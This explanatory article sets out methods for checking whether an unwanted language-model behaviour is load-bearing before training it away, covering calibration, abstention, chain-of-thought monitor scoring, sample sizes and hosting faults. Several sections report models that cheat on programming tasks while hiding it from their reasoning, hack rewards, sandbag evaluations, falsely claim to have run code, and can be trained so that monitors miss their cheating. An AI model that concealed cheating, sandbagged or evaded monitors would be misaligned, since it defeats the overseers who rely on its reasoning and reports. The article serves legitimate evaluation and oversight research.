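# How to tell whether an unwanted model behaviour is load-bearing before training it away

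## What it means for an unwanted behaviour to be load-bearing

Some language models switch between Chinese and English while reasoning in writing, which looks like a defect and makes their reasoning harder to follow. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that blocking the switching in one such model lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems posed in Chinese by 5.6 percentage points.

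A behaviour is load-bearing if removing it leaves some valued outcome worse than it would be after a matched change that keeps the behaviour. Developers routinely train out habits that they or their users dislike, such as hedging, refusing, reasoning at length or voicing distress. Some of these habits are only a nuisance, but others have benefits that nobody notices until the habit is gone. It is worth checking for such benefits before training, because a full training run is expensive and a loss that nobody measures remains in the released model.

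### How a model acquires its habits

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it shapes how the model answers, including its tone, how readily it refuses, and how long it reasons.

The simplest form of training is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example responses and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) to make similar responses more probable. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of examples. In the version described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the model writes 16 responses to each question and a rule checks whether each final answer is right. Each response then gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training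 makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Because the advantage applies to the whole response, a phrase that merely happened to appear in high-scoring responses can become more probable along with the reasoning that earned the score. Developers can also use the reward to discourage a specific behaviour directly. To reduce language switching, DeepSeek-AI added a reward term equal to the share of words in the target language.

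When no rule can check the quality of an answer, developers have a person or a model pick the better of two. They then train a separate reward model on these choices and use its scores for reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

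A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its final answer. Activations are the numbers that the model's layers compute for each token when predicting the next one. A user may see the chain of thought but never sees the activations. Several of the tests for whether a behaviour is load-bearing involve reading or changing activations.

### Load as a difference between two outcomes

Written as a formula, the definition is a subtraction:

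load = (outcome after a matched change that leaves the behaviour in place) − (outcome after the behaviour's removal)

A higher score on the outcome must mean a better result. If the load is above zero by more than the noise between runs, the behaviour is load-bearing for that outcome. A load near zero means the behaviour is idle for that outcome, and a negative load means it was doing harm.

Suppose a model restates every question before answering, and it solves 82% of a test set. A developer trains the habit away, and the score drops to 75%. The developer also trains a control for the same number of steps, on prompts from the same source, towards a preference unrelated to restating. The control still restates questions, and it scores 79%. The habit's load is the difference between the two scores after training, 79 − 75 = 4 points. The other 3 points of the 7-point drop come from the extra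 training, whatever its target. If the control had also scored 75%, the habit would not have been load-bearing on this test, even though the score fell.

Suppose the same developer also counts how often users notice that the model has misread their question, and finds 60% with the control and 35% after removal (invented numbers again). The load on that outcome is 25 points. Whether a habit is load-bearing, and by how much, therefore depends on which outcome is measured. In the language-switching case, for example, the block lowered the accuracy of Li and colleagues' model on one set of problems but raised it on another, drawn from the Chinese college entrance examination.

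How the behaviour is removed also matters. Li and colleagues blocked every token of the other language while the model ran, and they acknowledge that such a hard constraint may itself reduce accuracy. DeepSeek-AI used the training reward on a different, smaller model and found that mathematics scores were comparable and coding scores slightly worse. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare their results directly.

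Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, make a cleaner comparison by testing two interventions on the same reasoning steps in the same small model. Their puzzles are chains of lookups over made-up words, and the model states each intermediate result. In one test, they replaced a stated result with a different one, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The final answer changed to the one the false step implied in 88.2% of cases. In the other, they left the text alone and overwrote the activations at that step with activations from a run in which the step had the other value. The answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases, against 11.3% when they overwrote a random position. On the easiest puzzles, the two tests differed by 20 points. This may be partly because the model can reread the edited text. A percentage of "load-bearing"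 steps is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which intervention was used.

The choice of comparison can change the verdict just as much. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started from a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks while keeping the cheating out of its chain of thought. A monitor, meaning a second model that reads the reasoning and flags problems, caught 1.4% of the cheats. After training that rewarded reasoning informative about the output, it caught 37.4%. To test whether longer reasoning explained the gain, the researchers trained a control model that was rewarded for length alone and wrote chains of nearly the same average length. The monitor caught 3.9% of its cheats, so length explains very little of the gain. The experiment restored a signal, whereas the formula describes removing one, but the logic of the matched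 control is the same.

### Three ways to carry a load

A behaviour may be part of how the model gets its answer. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer architecture, in which information moves only upwards through the layers while the model computes a token. If a task needs a long enough series of dependent steps, the model therefore has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as working memory for this reason. It distinguishes the necessity of thinking out loud, on tasks a model cannot do otherwise, from the propensity to do it.

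Not every written step serves as working memory, though. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes steps that do from after-the-fact rationalisation, where the model has already settled on an answer and the explanation plays no part in producing it. How often each occurs depends heavily on the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a 9-billion-parameter model had solved correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, removed everything after that step and made the model continue. The error led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The mathematics problems had received a different kind of corruption from the rest, which makes that comparison less reliable, so Jia and Mu also compared the same kind across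 tasks. Altered numbers still led to wrong answers far more often on harder arithmetic, in 64.5% of cases, than on the grade-school problems.

Their test shows whether written steps constrain what follows, but not quite that the model needs them, because a model might copy a planted error and still get the answer right with no written steps. Measuring the load as defined here requires comparing the model's answers with and without the written reasoning.

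A behaviour can also be useful because it gives someone information, in which case the valued outcome lies outside the model. For example, a hedge can prompt a reader to check the answer. Korbak and colleagues note that models exploiting a flaw in their reward sometimes write "Let's hack" in their reasoning, which a monitor can detect. Training such phrases away might leave every accuracy score unchanged but stop the monitor from catching the exploit. A sentence can reveal what a model is about to do without causing it, so Jia and Mu seem to go too far when they argue that the written trace carries no signal on easy tasks, where the model's answer doesn't depend on its written reasoning.

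Finally, the unwanted behaviour may share internal mechanisms with an ability worth keeping, so that training on one changes the other. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such links in *Behavioral Couplings*. They trained models on 1,000 documents about a fictitious character, Ducky, who explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. When they then fine-tuned the models on the duck-like explanations alone, the models began urging users to let friendships lapse. Across three such characters and two models, the behaviour left out of fine-tuning appeared in 23% to 93% of responses. It did not appear in models fine-tuned without first being trained on the documents.

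This is only suggestive evidence about removal. Hahm and colleagues brought out a behaviour by training its partner, but they did not show that deleting one damages the other. When they first trained the unwanted partner away, the model could still learn the wanted behaviour. Even if training one behaviour brings out another, removing the first may not damage the second, so the effect of removal needs a separate test.

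By contrast, an idle by-product is a habit that training reinforced by accident and that nothing else depends on. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces one model habit, putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors, to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the habit then spread to responses outside it. It is very reasonable to guess that this habit was idle, but OpenAI reports no test of whether removing it made the models worse in other ways.

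### Behaviour, cause and expression

Suppose the behaviour is a model's tendency to qualify its answers when it is likely to be wrong. Its cause is whatever inside the model tracks the chance of error and influences the wording, and its expression is the wording itself, such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". A penalty on those words acts on the expression first. The resulting text doesn't show whether the penalty has only removed the reader's warning, leaving the internal estimate intact, or has also eroded the estimate and anything else that depends on it.

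OpenAI suppressed the expression of the goblin habit in GPT‑5.5, but the tendency was still in the weights. The model had started training before OpenAI found the source of the habit, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention the creatures. It also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, for anyone who wants the goblins back.

A model can also have the cause of a behaviour without showing the behaviour. After Hahm and colleagues trained a model on text about Ducky, and before they trained it further, it never discouraged a friendship in their tests. But prompts to explain science like a rubber duck, with no mention of friendship, brought out the behaviour in 45% of responses.

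The absence of a behaviour straight after training is therefore weak evidence that it has gone. For this reason, *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) measures how far the behaviour disappears at once, how far it returns under further training, and how much general ability survives. Measuring load calls for the same caution. If an intervention only stops a model from expressing a behaviour, the measured loss is the load of expressing it, and removing its cause could lead to a larger loss.

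### Why the question comes before training

Side effects are easy to miss because developers mostly measure what they expect to change. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) points out that fixed benchmarks score models along axes chosen in advance. Tests that reduce an answer to "yes" or "no" miss still more, since two models can give the same word but hedge or justify it differently. The paper's method gives the old and new models the same prompts, has a language model propose a description of how the answers differ, and has another check that description on fresh answers without being told which model wrote them. In tests with 36 personas planted by prompt, the method recovered the planted trait in every run. But it needs both models, so it can't catch a side effect of training until after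 at least a small trial run.

Some side effects of training are too odd for anyone to have listed in advance. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), researchers trained a model to describe its own behaviour, which should make oversight easier. Afterwards, a detector working from the model's activations was worse at spotting when the model had falsely claimed to run code. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 0.858 to 0.684, and the researchers do not know why. When they gave the training to a separate observer role instead, the figure was 0.854. According to a summary by Nature Asia, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT‑4o to write insecure code, and it then showed troubling behaviour on subjects unrelated to coding. This kind of spillover can depend on settings that look trivial. *Why does training on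 insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, singles out the rank in LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. The rank limits how complex a change the training can make.

A developer who discovers a loss can return to an earlier copy of the model, but then loses everything the model has learned since. The other option is repair, which so far seems to work only partially. Anwar and colleagues trained a large open model to shorten its chain of thought. On a set of hard science questions, a judge's rating of how complete and readable the reasoning was fell modestly, from 3.794 to 3.480 out of 4. Further training to restore the quality of the reasoning recovered 56.3% of the loss on those questions, 42.4% on a broader knowledge test and 23.6% on competition mathematics. The repair training had used science questions, and it worked best on them. It also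 kept only 72.5% to 82.2% of the tokens saved by the first round of training.

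## Measuring what could be lost before changing the model

A developer who suspects that a model's hedges help readers needs a numerical measure that would get worse without them. It is best to choose that measure before training, because afterwards it is tempting to pick whichever one looks fine. The developer should also keep the questions, the judge and a copy of the original model, and rerun the test on both the original and the changed model after training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones.

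Which number to choose depends on what the habit might be doing:

| Habit | What it might do | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the question | Hold part of the computation | Accuracy, on hard and easy items separately |
| Hedging | Show a reader which answers to check | Calibration error and Brier score |
| Saying "I don't know" | Prevent invented answers | How often the model declines unanswerable questions, and how often answerable ones |
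| Mentioning a cheat in the reasoning | Alert a monitor | The monitor's sensitivity and specificity |
| Any of these | Share machinery with another ability | A broad set of tests with no obvious link to the habit |

Easy problems alone aren't enough to test the first case. When Jia and Mu planted errors in a model's reasoning, far fewer answers became wrong on easy problems than on hard ones, so a test made only of easy problems would probably miss most of the model's dependence on the behaviour. For shared machinery, it is much less clear what to test, since the affected ability could be almost anything.

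### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Measuring this takes a confidence score and a correctness label for each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three sources of confidence scores: the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, the confidence it states in words ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another. The last two matter most to users, who see only the text. Token probabilities are still worth recording, because if training away the hedges makes the text less calibrated but not the token probabilities, the model has probably kept its internal estimate of confidence.

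Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between each answer's confidence p and its correctness y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

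Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Suppose a model gives ten answers. It states six flatly, five of which are right, and puts "probably" in front of the other four, two of which are right. Suppose readers take a flat answer to be 90% likely to be right and a hedged one 50%. The flat answers are right 83.3% of the time, 6.7 points less than readers expect, and the hedged ones are right exactly as often as readers expect, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.04. For the Brier score, the five correct flat answers contribute 0.01 each, the wrong one 0.81 and the four hedged ones 0.25 each, which gives (0.05 + 0.81 + 1.00) ÷ 10 = 0.186.

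Now the developer trains the hedges away, and the model gives the same ten answers without them. Accuracy is still 70%, so an accuracy benchmark would show no change. But readers now take every answer to be 90% likely, so the ECE rises to 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.20 and the Brier score to (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25.

The two scores can disagree. If the model put "70% sure" before every answer, its ECE would be zero, but readers couldn't tell which answers to check. Its Brier score would be 0.21, worse than with the original hedges. ECE also depends on how the developer draws the bins, and its estimates are biased, so it makes sense to report both scores. The 90% and 50% are assumptions. A developer could replace them by asking readers how likely they think each kind of answer is to be right, as long as it asks before training.

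Published results are not much help here. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports or model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, even though there is evidence that post-training can harm calibration.

### Abstention

Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that stops abstaining can appear to improve. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines to answer 20. After training, it guesses at those 20 and gets 5 right. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but its wrong answers rise from 10 to 25. If the benchmark deducted a point for each wrong answer, the model's score would fall from 60 to 50.

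A test of abstention has to count wrong answers separately from abstentions. It also has to mix unanswerable questions, such as those with a false premise or a missing fact, with similar answerable ones. If every question were unanswerable, a model that declined them all would get full marks.

### Scoring a monitor

A monitor can miss the behaviour or raise false alarms. Its sensitivity, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of runs with the behaviour that it flags. Its specificity, or true negative rate (TNR), is the share of runs without the behaviour that it leaves alone. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, multiply the two:

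g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The name comes from the geometric mean, √(TPR × TNR), which is squared to penalise failures more heavily. A monitor that decides by coin flip scores 0.25, and one that flags every run scores zero.

Suppose a model cheats on 40 of 100 programming tasks. A monitor reads its reasoning and flags 32 of the 40 cheating runs and 6 of the 60 honest ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is 0.80 and the true negative rate (TNR) is 0.90, so the score is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A developer then trains the model to stop mentioning its cheating. The model still cheats on 40 tasks, but the monitor now flags only 12 of those runs, along with 3 honest ones. The score falls to 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285, only slightly above the 0.25 expected from flagging runs by coin flip.

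F1, a more familiar measure, combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct. It is a poor choice here because it changes with how common the behaviour is, and the training is usually meant to make the behaviour rarer. A blog post, *CoT monitorability* (2026), gives an example in which the monitor has a TPR and TNR of 0.99 for every model. The F1 formula gives 0.99 for a model that cheats 90% of the time and 0.66 for one that cheats 1% of the time. (The post prints 0.33 for the second, which seems to be a slip.) The g-mean² is 0.98 for both.

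The product doesn't show which of the two rates is low. A monitor with a TPR of 0.64 and no false alarms gets the same score as one with 0.80 on both rates, although it misses 36% of the cases instead of 20%. Where missed cases are dangerous, the developer needs to look at the TPR on its own.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a particular run shows the behaviour. In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, a model picks answer D in a four-way question 25% of the time by chance, and 85% of the time when the prompt contains a hint that D is right. Any single D might be due to the hint or to luck. But the hint raised the rate by 60 points, so it must account for at least 0.60 ÷ 0.85 = 71% of the D answers. A monitor that flags at least 71% of them as influenced by the hint gets full marks for sensitivity, and one that flags 60% gets 0.60 ÷ 0.71 = 0.85. Guan and colleagues call this the minimal-criterion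 TPR, and the score becomes:

g-mean² = minimal-criterion TPR × √(TNR with the hint × TNR without it)

The TNR with the hint covers only runs in which the model did not choose D. If the two TNRs were 0.81 and 1.00, the score would be 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765. This version is rather lenient. In the example, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so the hint explains 94% of the D answers, but a monitor needs to flag only 71% of them.

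### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a suite of 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, in three groups.

In intervention evaluations, researchers change something in the prompt and have the monitor judge whether the change influenced the answer. The changes include hints in multiple-choice questions, a patient's own diagnosis added to a medical case, a user's opinion about who is wrong in a personal dispute, and stored memories that reveal a user's gender. Another is a statement that the model will not be deployed if it shows dangerous knowledge, which gives it a reason to fail on purpose, or "sandbag".

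Process evaluations use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known routes to the answer. Experts listed the theorems that each route requires, and the monitor checks the reasoning for one of those routes. For a question about the speed of a muon, the list contains spacetime interval invariance, the Lorentz factor, and time dilation combined with hyperbolic identities. The evaluations count only correct answers, because a model that gets the answer wrong may have followed a valid route and made an arithmetic error. This leaves no clear negatives, so Guan and colleagues set the true negative rate to 1, which makes the score equal to the sensitivity.

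In outcome-property evaluations, the result shows what the model did. If the unit tests pass on an impossible programming task, the model must have cheated. Other environments give an agent broken tools and check whether it admits it couldn't finish, or give it a secret sabotage task alongside its ordinary work.

The monitor can see the chain of thought alone, the actions and final answer alone, or everything. The difference between its scores with everything and with only the actions and final answer gives developers a rough idea of how much they could lose by changing how the model reasons. The score also depends on the monitor's ability, since a monitor that can't read French will fail on honest French reasoning, so developers need to use the same monitor before and after training. They also need to record reasoning length, because longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor.

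OpenAI released part of the suite on April 23, 2026. The release contains most of the datasets and the code for g-mean², but leaves out evaluations that rely on private or restricted data (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Some evaluations are only partly included. The process mathematics set has only its problems from the AIME, a school competition, and the impossible programming set has only those from the public LiveBench benchmark. The release also includes a scaffold that uses mock model and monitor outputs to show how to run the evaluations, but OpenAI does not support it as a working framework.

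The release also corrects a fault in the intervention scores. Each question gets 30 runs with the intervention and 30 without, and some useless hints will look effective by chance. A monitor is then penalised for failing to find an influence that never existed. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is real, requiring it to exceed 1.96 standard errors, and compute the score from the other 40%. Using the same runs for both would exaggerate the effect, because runs in which chance inflated it are more likely to pass the test. If fewer than 10% of the questions pass, they report no score.

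The correction changed one of their own findings. Monitorability on the sandbagging evaluation had appeared to drop late in a large training run, but by then the model had almost stopped sandbagging and the score was mostly noise. Under the new rule, the late part of the run has too few valid questions to report a score. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same score and two-stage filter, so at least one other developer has adopted the method. Because the filter is applied to each model separately, the models before and after a change may be scored on different questions. A developer can avoid this by comparing them only on questions that pass the filter for both.

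### Losses that an evaluation can hide

Suppose a benchmark has 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones. After training, accuracy rises from 95% to 96% on the easy questions and falls from 40% to 30% on the hard ones. The overall score goes from 89.5% to 89.4%, so the change looks negligible.

Something similar can happen with narrow behaviours. Guan and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for mentioning three topics in its reasoning, including reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They found that monitorability fell slightly on the impossible programming tasks, one of 13 evaluations, but did not fall in general.

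OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, that show why it helps to check more than the headline score. GPT-5.4 scored 62.6%, close to GPT-5.2's 63.3%. The score fell from 42.0% to 40.1% on the hard subset and rose from 94.5% to 96.6% on the "consensus" subset. Within the consensus results, however, GPT-5.4 asked for much less context and did worse at asking when information might be missing. Some users surely find such questions tiresome, and a developer who trained them away and checked only the consensus score would have seen an improvement.

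A saturated benchmark, on which models already score near the top, is also a bad place to look for a loss, because a model may lose a good deal of ability before it fails questions that are very easy for it. OpenAI retired two tests of resistance to malicious instructions from its GPT-6 Astra card because recent models had saturated them. Questions that the current model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others are more useful. The developer should pick them with one batch of runs and measure the baseline with another, for the same reason that Guan and colleagues split theirs.

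Language-model judges are another source of error, because their grades may depend on length and tone as well as correctness. GPT-5.4's HealthBench answers averaged 3,311 characters against 2,676 for GPT-5.2, so the comparison mixes a change in substance with a change in length. A simple check is to add or delete hedges in the current model's answers without changing the facts, then grade them again. If the grades change, the judge is partly grading style.

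Guan and colleagues ran a similar test on their monitor. They wrote cases in which a model mentions a hint and gives the hinted answer, but for other reasons, and the monitor rarely flagged them. GPT-5.4 still appeared to do substantially worse on two groups of evaluations when the suite was later run on it. In many of the runs OpenAI inspected from the memory evaluation, the model's reasoning openly used the stored memory and the monitor flagged it. The separate grader found no bias in the final answer, so each of these flags counted as a false alarm. OpenAI judged that mismatches between monitor and grader might explain much of both drops, and decided to leave the two evaluations responsible out of future cards until it had fixed them.

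### How many questions a two-point drop requires

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ between two models that answer the same questions. In slightly simplified form, it is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × V ÷ δ²

V is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' scores. The z terms depend on the accepted error rates. For a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

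When answers are simply right or wrong, V is very nearly the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that V is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. At 80% accuracy, this is 0.16. A two-point drop would then mean that about 9% of the questions went from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right. Detecting it takes:

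n ≈ 7.85 × 0.16 ÷ 0.02² = 3,140 questions

At 50% accuracy, each model has to answer about 4,900 questions. Detecting a one-point drop instead of a two-point drop quadruples either figure. If the developer compares only the two averages, without matching the answers question by question, V doubles, and each model has to answer about 6,300 questions.

Many benchmarks are far smaller than this. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 questions, and Wang calculates that two models at around 50% accuracy must differ by about 8 points for the difference to be significant, even with matched answers. Averaging many answers to each question reduces this to 2 to 4 points. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness in the output) to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variance between questions.

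The developer can get a first estimate of V by running the current model twice. If the two runs disagree on 8% of questions, the formula gives about 1,570 questions. This is probably a minimum, since a retrained model should differ from the original more than the original differs from itself. The same two runs can serve as a null test, like the one in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). If the analysis finds a difference between the model and itself, the analysis is faulty.

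Related questions give less information than the same number of independent ones. MGSM has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each. Miller found that its true standard error was 1.88 times the estimate that treats the questions as independent. A developer using such a test would need about 3.5 times as many questions as a formula that assumes independence suggests.

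The developer needs the required number of questions in each group they want to draw a conclusion about. In the earlier example with 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, detecting the ten-point drop would take about 190 hard questions, but detecting the overall drop of 0.1 points would take more than 700,000 mixed ones. When measuring a monitor's sensitivity, only runs that contain the behaviour count towards the sample size. With 40 cheating runs and a sensitivity of 0.80, the standard error is about 6 points, however many honest runs there are.

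Measuring many outcomes produces false alarms. With 20 independent outcomes and a 5% significance threshold, a developer should expect about one apparent change by chance alone. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and corrected for all 36 pairwise comparisons. Of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking, three, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant. Question-by-question results were not public, and comparing the models on each question might have shown more of the gaps to be significant. A developer can limit false alarms by naming a few main outcomes in advance and treating unexpected changes in other outcomes as leads to retest on new questions.

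A behaviour may still be load-bearing even if a test finds no significant drop in performance without it. To show that it isn't, the developer has to decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then show that the confidence interval excludes a loss of that size. On HumanEval, with one answer per question and accuracy near 50%, two models with identical scores could still differ by nearly 8 points in true ability.

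## Checking that the behaviour is real and where it came from

An unwanted behaviour can come from the software running a model rather than from the model itself, and adding more test questions can't correct for this. In August 2025, some users who wrote to Claude in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to a misconfiguration on some of its servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. The behaviour looks a lot like the language switching that Li and colleagues studied, so a developer might have wanted to train it away. Anthropic instead fixed it by undoing the change to the servers. Its regular evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

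### The dispute over illegible reasoning in DeepSeek-R1

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 models and found that some, including DeepSeek-R1, often drifted into nonsense phrases, random words and non-English characters while reasoning, then returned to coherent prose for the final answer. To test whether the illegible text contributed to the answers, Jose cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold and made the models answer from the legible part. Accuracy fell by 53%. On the face of it, the models relied heavily on text that a monitor would struggle to read.

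The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist had used R1 a good deal and found its reasoning almost always readable. To them, Jose's examples looked more like the output of a badly configured server. Jose had reached R1 through OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of several companies hosting the model. Jose's requests had gone to a host called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist reran the experiment with Jose's code and settings but a different host, Novita. In both runs, R1 answered 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three times each without seeing the multiple-choice options. GPT-4o then scored how illegible each chain of thought was.

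| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Scored 3 or above | 79.3% | 33% |
| Scored 5 or above | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Scored 7 or above | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Nostalgebraist calculated the Targon percentages from Jose's published data. The paper gives 29.4% for scores of 7 or above, and nostalgebraist could not explain the difference. Either way, no output from Novita scored above 5.

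Novita's lower error rate suggests that it was not running a degraded copy of R1 that happened to be more readable, because a degraded copy should not make fewer mistakes than a faithful one. Jose remembered getting legible reasoning from hosts that labelled their copies as quantised, meaning that they stored the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. But as far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts in the comparison used the same 8-bit precision, though this is weaker evidence than the error rates. Neither copy can be checked against an official version, since DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service.

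The accuracy results are a little weaker than they look. The 11.5-point fall in wrong answers is about three standard errors if the 300 answers from each host count as independent. But most of it comes from a rise in partially correct answers, and fully correct answers rose by only 3.9 points, about one standard error. Nostalgebraist also compared the hosts on the questions where Targon's reasoning had been least legible, with an average score of at least 7, and found that 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. This probably exaggerates the gap, because the questions were selected for how badly the Targon run went, and a second Targon run might well have done better on them too.

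The judge also had faults. Only three of Novita's outputs scored as high as 5, and GPT-4o explained one of those scores partly by saying that the chemical notation might confuse readers who didn't know it. A judge that rates text as less legible because it contains chemical notation will tend to find more illegibility on harder questions, which is the pattern Jose had reported. The post *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) also describes difficulty in reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and limits to using a language model as the judge.

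In a reply, Jose accepts most of this, calls the evidence of contamination by bad hosting "pretty convincing" and concedes that the paper does not properly support some of its claims. Jose had relied on OpenRouter's labels and says that a capability test on each host would have been the right way to choose one. Jose also mentions feedback that the judge had inflated some scores for reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. Jose defends some of the other results, including those for Qwen models, which Jose thinks, without much confidence, may depend less on the host.

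### What illegible reasoning should be compared with

Jose disagreed that the rerun was strong evidence against the gibberish helping the model, because illegible reasoning might be worse than legible reasoning but still better than no reasoning. Nostalgebraist agreed, and said the original claim was only that the gibberish didn't help relative to legible reasoning. Nostalgebraist suspected that Targon's gibberish was also no better than stopping early, but had not tested this.

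In an invented example, a model answers 40% of questions correctly when its reasoning turns to gibberish halfway through, 20% when the researcher cuts the reasoning off at that point, and 55% when the second half is legible. The gibberish has a load of 40 − 20 = 20 points compared with cutting the reasoning off, and 40 − 55 = −15 points compared with legible text. The developer should expect a penalty on illegible text to raise accuracy if it makes the model write the same reasoning in plain English, and to lower it if it makes the model stop reasoning early. The developer therefore needs some idea of what the model will do instead before choosing the comparison.

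Neither experiment on R1 isolates the effect of legibility. Cutting off the reasoning removes the gibberish, but it also makes the reasoning shorter and discards anything useful that came later. A better control would be to cut legible chains of thought at the same points and check whether accuracy falls as much. Switching to Novita changed everything about how the model ran, so a fault at Targon could have produced both the gibberish and the wrong answers without either causing the other.

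A cleaner test would use one working host, sample many responses to each question and compare the legible ones with the rest. Jose had tried something close to this, with 100 samples for each of 100 questions, and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. The two did correlate on many individual questions, positively on some and negatively on others. Chance would produce some of these correlations, and even a real one wouldn't show that legibility was the cause, because a model may write more clearly when it already knows how to solve the problem.

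### Hosting faults that look like habits

The R1 case isn't an isolated one. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on a standard reference implementation and on five popular inference engines, the programs that generate text from a model's weights. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same. A small model distilled from R1 scored 78.5% on grade-school mathematics with the reference implementation and 61.9% with Ollama, one of the engines. On GPQA, its outputs were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter with Ollama, so a researcher using that engine might have concluded that the model reasons briefly.

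Much of the accuracy gap came from two of Ollama's default settings. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt, and removing it raised the model's mathematics score by 7.4 points. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written, and turning that off raised the score by 11.7 points. Because the penalty suppresses repetition, a developer who left it on while measuring how often a model restates the question would probably get too low a figure.

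Other differences come from rounding and are harder to remove. When Pape and colleagues turned off prefix caching, a technique for reusing earlier computation, the same model's GPQA score rose by 3.5 points on Ollama and fell by 0.5 on another engine. A 3.5-point change could hide a two-point loss from training or be mistaken for one. The developer should use the same engine, version and settings for the tests before and after training.

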